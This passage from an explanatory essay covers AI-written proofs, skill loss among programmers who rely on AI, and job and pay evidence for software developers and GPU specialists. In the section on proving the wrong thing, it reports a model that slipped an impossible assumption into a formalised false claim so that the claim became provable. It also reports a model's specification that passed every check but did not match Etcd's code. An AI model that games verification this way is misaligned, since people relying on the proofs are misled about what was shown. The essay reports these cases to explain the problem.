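Claude's proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. But they assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors much less common in servers and PCs than x86. Eight days later, Leip (2026) reported in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that models and human experts had worked together on a proof that covers an x86 Linux program from start to finish.

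### Proving the wrong thing

Anthropic's proofs show that the test programs finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of their internal checks, but not that the libraries give the right answers, so an image library that returned a black picture for every file could pass.

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In the rounding example, the specification might require the function to return a whole number of dollars within 50 cents of the price. Both functions satisfy this for every price, so a checker would accept a proof of either, and the shop would still not know what it charges for a $2.50 item.

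Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe how a false claim can become provable when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. In one test, a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version of the claim could be proved.

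A model can also prove something about the wrong program. When researchers had Claude write a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

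In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. Readers used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on it and other experts had reviewed it. That assumption is no longer safe now that proofs take little effort to produce.

### Can users still check the output?

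FORTRAN's users could ignore index registers because the compiler handled them correctly, but users of generated Python can ignore the code only if a person or a test catches the cases where it does not do what they meant. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes much of the new interest in proof to the "hole in our understanding" that AI-written programs leave. People who learn to program with AI may also be less able to work out what such programs do.

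*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

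The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

The effect depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

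| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked AI a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

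The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable. The comparison between people with and without AI is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random, but six people in the group without AI had full marks on a related quiz beforehand, compared with three in the AI group. The experiment also covered less than an hour of learning with a chat assistant from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought from the user.

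For now, some people still need to learn Trio so they can check code that uses it. The people who write the tests need to know what can go wrong, and errors in programs that do several things at once are notoriously hard to trigger by testing.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found a similar pattern in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, which gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI, but that their later ability to work without it stays the same or declines. It adds that this does not prove AI is eroding learning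 at scale, partly because employers and software companies measure what people produce, not what they learn.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for major international programming contests, where AI is banned. The study's explanation is that qualifying screens out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better.

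## Jobs and pay: which technical skills have become scarce

If the compiler analogy is right about the labour market, better tools should reduce the need for low-level specialists and make other skills scarce. A skill is scarce when employers want more of it than they can hire at the current wage, so they have to pay more. Job numbers alone don't measure scarcity, because an occupation can shrink while the pay of those who remain in it rises. Economists have good evidence on how automation changed pay and employment across whole occupations, but much less on GPU programmers, because official statistics group them with all other software developers.

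### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, yet the two occupations changed in opposite directions. The figures come from Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, and the pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation:

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
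| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were left for people. Automation took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping, so their remaining work was solving problems that need training and judgement. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as checking stock against price rules, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

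Their model assumes that each job combines easy and hard tasks, and that each worker has to do all of them. Anyone who can do a hard task can do the easier ones, but not the reverse. When a machine takes over an occupation's hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. When it takes over the easy tasks, employment falls and pay rises.

When a job loses its easy tasks, workers who could do the whole job can still do the rest, but they now have to spend all day on the hard tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that this "winnows out less expert workers" and raises the value of the expertise that remains.

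To test the model, they compared US government job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 and identified the tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mainly to one field. Across 303 occupations, losing easy tasks or gaining expert ones was associated with higher pay and lower employment, relative to other occupations. Losing expert tasks or gaining easy ones was associated with lower pay and higher employment.

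Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them, regardless of how difficult the tasks were. A tool can therefore shrink an occupation just by removing some of its tasks.

These are correlations over four decades, and the measure of expertise is indirect. It would probably underrate GPU programming, because the field's vocabulary includes everyday words such as "warp", "kernel" and "tile".

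### A GPU programmer in the model

A kernel specialist's easy tasks include trying different tile sizes and adapting a finished kernel to a slightly different operation. Tools such as TorchInductor and Helion already search for good versions of a kernel automatically. If automation stops at these tasks, specialists will spend their time on ideas like FlashAttention's running softmax. Few people can come up with such ideas, so the model predicts fewer specialists with higher pay.

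Agents have also begun to do the expert tasks, and GPT-6 Astra has already written kernels that run faster than those written by experts. If a programmer who has never heard of warps can get such a kernel from an agent and check that it works, many more people will be able to tune GPU code. The economic model then predicts that more people will do this work, at lower pay.

Within a few years, a specialist could first gain from tools that automate routine tasks and then lose from tools that automate expert ones. Pay might not fall in the second case, because the remaining workers also produce more. In an example from MIT teaching slides (2026), an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks, all of them expert, and its pay stays flat or falls.

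The same tool can also affect two occupations differently. In 2012, machine learning researchers needed expertise to write GPU code. Nvidia's cuDNN library later removed much of that task, which let more people become researchers. It also created work for the engineers at Nvidia who wrote its kernels.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that customers buy a lot more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper. The number of jobs depends on this:

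jobs = sales / output per worker

If a tool doubles each worker's output, employment rises only if sales more than double. Economists measure how strongly sales respond to price by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that programmers' wages are the only cost, so that doubling output per worker halves the price. With a constant elasticity e, sales grow by a factor of 2ᵉ and jobs by a factor of 2ᵉ / 2:

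| Elasticity | Sales | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 29% fewer |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as high | 41% more |

If wages are the only cost, higher productivity increases employment when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. That threshold rises if the product has other costs, as machine learning does. If wages are half the cost and chips the other half, doubling programmers' output cuts the price by only 25%. An elasticity of 1.5 then raises sales by 54%, and 23% of the jobs disappear. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4.

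Faster kernels may lead companies to buy more GPUs, which can increase demand for kernel specialists even though each of them gets more done.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that limited demand could also explain the loss of accounting clerk jobs. Companies may have needed only so much bookkeeping, and therefore fewer clerks as each one worked faster. But this doesn't easily explain why the clerks' pay rose by 39%.

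Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for GPU code. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s benefited when programming became cheaper, because customers asked for so much more of it. The same may not happen when a tool can also do the additional work.

### What happened to Flash programmers

Flash was a popular set of Adobe tools for building animated and interactive websites. In 2010, Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support it, and its use collapsed. In *The death of a technical skill*, Horton and Tambe (2025) used data from an online freelance market to study how this affected people who had learned Flash.

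Hours of Flash work fell sharply, but according to an earlier summary of *The Death of a Technical Skill*, hourly wages hardly changed. Wages held up because programmers left Flash as fast as the jobs disappeared. To take invented numbers, if a market with 1,000 openings and 2,000 specialists shrinks to 300 openings and 600 specialists, there are still two specialists for each opening, so employers have no more bargaining power than before. A draft of the study by Horton and Tambe found that the effective supply of workers per Flash opening stayed the same. Younger and less specialised programmers were especially quick to leave, as were those with other skills to fall back on. Newcomers avoided Flash altogether.

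Programmers left Flash before their wages fell because they had valued the work partly for skills they could use later. After Steve Jobs's announcement, another year of Flash experience was worth much less, so the work became less attractive at the same wage. Horton and Tambe conclude that employers can't avoid a shortage of workers by sticking to older technology, because people want extra pay to work on something with no future. Older workers mind less, since they have fewer years left to use a new skill.

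A stable wage is therefore weak evidence that a skill is still in demand. If agents made hand-written CUDA unnecessary, the remaining CUDA programmers might still earn high rates after most of the work had disappeared.

The study also suggests that skilled programmers can cope with the loss of a tool, but the conditions were favourable because freelancers can change their line of work between contracts and the rest of web development was growing in 2010. A programmer who can only write GPU code might not find equally good work elsewhere if agents are also doing the related jobs. Knowledge of how data moves through memory would be easier to reuse than knowledge of one programming language.

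### Programmers and developers in US statistics

US statistics divide the people who write software into two main occupations. By the definition in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn designs by developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. Software developers analyse what users need and design the software, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and some of them write the code as well. The projections for programmers, and the yearly openings for both occupations, are from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data:

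| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | −7.3% | +10.2% |
| Projected openings a year | 4,400 | 95,300 |

At first sight, the job figures fit the compiler analogy. There are fourteen times as many developers, who decide what to build, as programmers, who translate designs into code. Developers are also better paid, and their number is growing while the number of programmers shrinks. The bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming and to give some of the more skilled programming to developers.

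But the bureau notes that programmers' and developers' duties overlap in some businesses. Programmers who gain experience often become developers, and an employer can turn one into the other by changing a job title, so some of the decline in "programmers" may be relabeling.

Pay does not suggest a general shortage of programmers or developers. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 1.7% for programmers and 2.0% for developers and testers combined, compared with 3.0% for all US workers. One year is a short period, but in Autor and Thompson's model, relative pay would normally rise in an occupation that was shrinking because it had lost its easy tasks. The programmers' figures look more like those of an occupation that is losing tasks of every kind.

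The projections are also less certain than they look. In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) still forecast that software developer jobs would grow by 15.8%, or 267,700, from 2024 to 2034. Six weeks later it replaced this with a forecast of 10.2%, or 174,700, from 2025 to 2035. *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. That warning may well apply to software, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

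These figures can't be used to track low-level skills, because the bureau counts people who write operating systems as software developers, along with people who make games and phone apps. If 5,000 of the 1.7 million developers specialised in GPU code and their number doubled, the total would rise by only 0.3%.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of young workers, using records from the payroll processor ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

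Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

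Software developers were among the young workers affected. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the first version of the study, as quoted in Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*.

Companies mostly stopped hiring beginners rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave their jobs than before. Base pay hardly changed, though it grew somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones, and that gap later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back mainly on their lower-paid beginners, which would increase average pay even if nobody's pay went up.

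The effect also depended on how people used AI. The researchers used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where users mostly hand over tasks from those where they mostly work on them with the model. Young people's employment fell where handing over tasks was common, but not where working with the model was common. In those collaborative occupations, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

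Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the explanation may be the difference between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, and language models are trained on the same textbooks. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. But part of this pattern may reflect education, because the link for young workers was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how many people in each occupation had degrees.

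In Autor and Thompson's model, experienced developers' pay should rise if AI is removing the easier tasks of software development and leaving them the rest. So far, their base salaries, at least, aren't rising. Salaries may be slow to adjust, or AI may also be removing some expert tasks.

### AI, interest rates or something else

Even without ChatGPT, three things could have reduced the number of jobs for young developers. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. These companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. A change in US tax law in 2022 stopped businesses from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

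Interest rates do not explain the general pattern well. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this sensitivity, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, was still about 18 percentage points. The shortfall also kept growing after rates peaked. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, so a slump in technology hiring can't fully explain the pattern either.

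That last test leaves out developers, however, so it provides little evidence about them. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that the fall in employment of young developers has "various" causes. They compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company, which removes the effect of anything that changes hiring across the whole company. In that comparison, the decline became noticeable only in 2024.

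A later start makes more sense if AI is responsible. The best AI systems solved 4.4% of one set of software engineering problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, so AI could hardly have replaced many developers in 2023. But the comparison within companies has become less reliable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, with improved data, the comparison's results still point in the same direction but depend more on how the calculation is set up.

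Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might want fewer of them with or without AI. But AI may be causing the shortfall by replacing what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points.

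Critics have raised other objections. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and attributed much of the pattern to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap they reported was 13 percentage points among ADP's customers, which are larger than average. It was only 2 points in a large US Census Bureau survey, where it could be due to chance.

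AI investment affects jobs separately from the effect of AI tools. Data centres need staff, and the bureau projects that employment in computing infrastructure and related services will grow by 25% in ten years, adding 120,400 jobs. Companies may also be paying for GPUs with money they would otherwise have spent on salaries. In most statistics, a company that stopped hiring for that reason would look the same as one that had replaced its beginners with agents. The comparison within companies can distinguish these two causes only if the spending reduces all kinds of hiring equally.

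There is strong evidence that beginners in occupations exposed to AI have had a harder time since 2022, and fairly good evidence that AI is part of the reason. The evidence is not enough to estimate how many young developers AI has replaced.

### GPU engineers and leading researchers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for the jobs that matter most to the compiler analogy: GPU performance engineers, machine learning engineers (who train models) and AI engineers (who usually build products on models that others have trained). Depending on the job, it might count them as software developers, data scientists or computer research scientists. It expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6% by 2035 and the number of computer research scientists by 21.8%, both much faster than the number of software developers.

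Job advertisements are a poor measure of demand. An employer can rename a developer's job "AI engineer" without changing the work, and research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they are less serious about filling.

The best evidence about low-level skill comes from comparing pay at two chipmakers, AMD and Nvidia. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported that AMD paid its AI software engineers much less than Nvidia and the AI laboratories did. The gap was clear between people in equivalent jobs, such as the engineers leading each company's PyTorch work. AMD apparently hadn't noticed because it compared its pay with that of Cisco, Juniper Networks and Arm, which are not known for this kind of software. Companies that competed for people who could write GPU kernels had driven up pay for that skill.

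Patel and colleagues gave no figures, and their employer, SemiAnalysis, was recruiting similar engineers itself. But AMD's software was slow, as one would expect from a company that underpaid for this skill, and it later improved a lot on the same chips.

Engineers who had turned AMD down also objected to the work, which they said felt like copying features that Nvidia's engineers had built two years earlier. Horton and Tambe's Flash programmers similarly considered how valuable their skills would be in the future. AMD was paying less than Nvidia, but if a job at Nvidia teaches more valuable skills, AMD has to pay more to hire the same person.

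Companies have paid top researchers very large sums. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years. That works out to $62.5 million a year, roughly what it costs to rent 2,200 H100s for a year at September 2026 prices. A researcher's ideas, like a kernel specialist's work, become more valuable the more computing they improve.

Such offers hardly affect official pay figures. The median pay of computer research scientists was $140,910 in May 2024 and $140,300 a year later. Higher pay for a few people at the top doesn't move a median, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey leaves out many bonuses. So the official data don't show whether the best researchers or kernel specialists are scarce. Companies' offers suggest that they were in 2025, before agents could write kernels as well as experts.

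Estimates of how many people have low-level skill also depend on who is counted. Patel and colleagues write that 4 million developers outside Nvidia build on CUDA. That would be about one in twelve software developers worldwide, based on SlashData's estimate of the total, but most of them probably call Nvidia's libraries and never write a kernel.

### Training specialists without junior jobs

The United States would need about 78,000 new software developers a year even if their total number stopped growing, because that many leave the occupation. Kernel specialists also retire and change careers. Their successors have traditionally learned by doing the simpler parts of the work, which are now the easiest to give to an AI agent.

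Employers used to recover most of the cost of training from this simpler work. Suppose a beginner costs $150,000 a year and does work worth $120,000. The employer in effect pays $30,000 a year to train a specialist. If an agent can do the same work for $20,000 a year, hiring the beginner costs $130,000 more than using the agent. Over four years, the cost of training one specialist rises from $120,000 to $520,000.

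The employer also risks losing the whole investment, because a trained specialist can move to a competitor that pays more, so every company would prefer to hire specialists whom others have trained. A company with 100,000 GPUs could still afford to train its own, since a single 10% speedup would save it hundreds of times the cost of the training. A small company that could not afford to do so would have to rely on shared code or agents.

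Chipmakers have another reason to pay for programmers' training, because chips are more valuable when more people can program them. Patel and colleagues describe how Nvidia gives GPUs to university laboratories and holds more than 500 sessions for developers at its yearly conference, including some on assembly code. Google has let students and researchers use its TPUs for free, which in 2020 allowed a secondary school pupil to train a model that could compete with OpenAI's GPT-2. Such programmes replace part of what a junior job provides, though they mostly reach people who are already interested.

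Beginners can also enter the field by proposing improvements to open-source projects such as FlashAttention, vLLM and SGLang, without being hired first. But they need GPUs to test their kernels, and learners inside companies now compete with AI agents for those GPUs.

Agents can both help and undermine training. A good one can explain any line of a kernel, which once required a patient colleague. In experiments on skill loss, people who asked for explanations learned more than those who let the AI do the work. But a beginner with a deadline has a strong incentive to hand the work over. An employer who wants specialists may have to set aside work for beginners to do by hand, even though an agent would finish it sooner.

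History gives some reason to expect that people will acquire new skills when there is money in them. The first compiler writers had to learn without predecessors to teach them. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues found that new kinds of work in the United States appeared in response to surges in demand at particular places and times, and created new expertise that earned extra pay. For example, factories built during the Second World War seem to have helped local workers into better-paid and more skilled jobs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*.

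But training specialists takes years. If companies hired too few beginners in 2023, the shortage of people with ten years' experience will not appear until 2033. Until then, existing specialists can do the work, so the problem may go unnoticed. Whether the shortage matters depends on how much of that work agents can do by then, and students choosing a career today have to guess.
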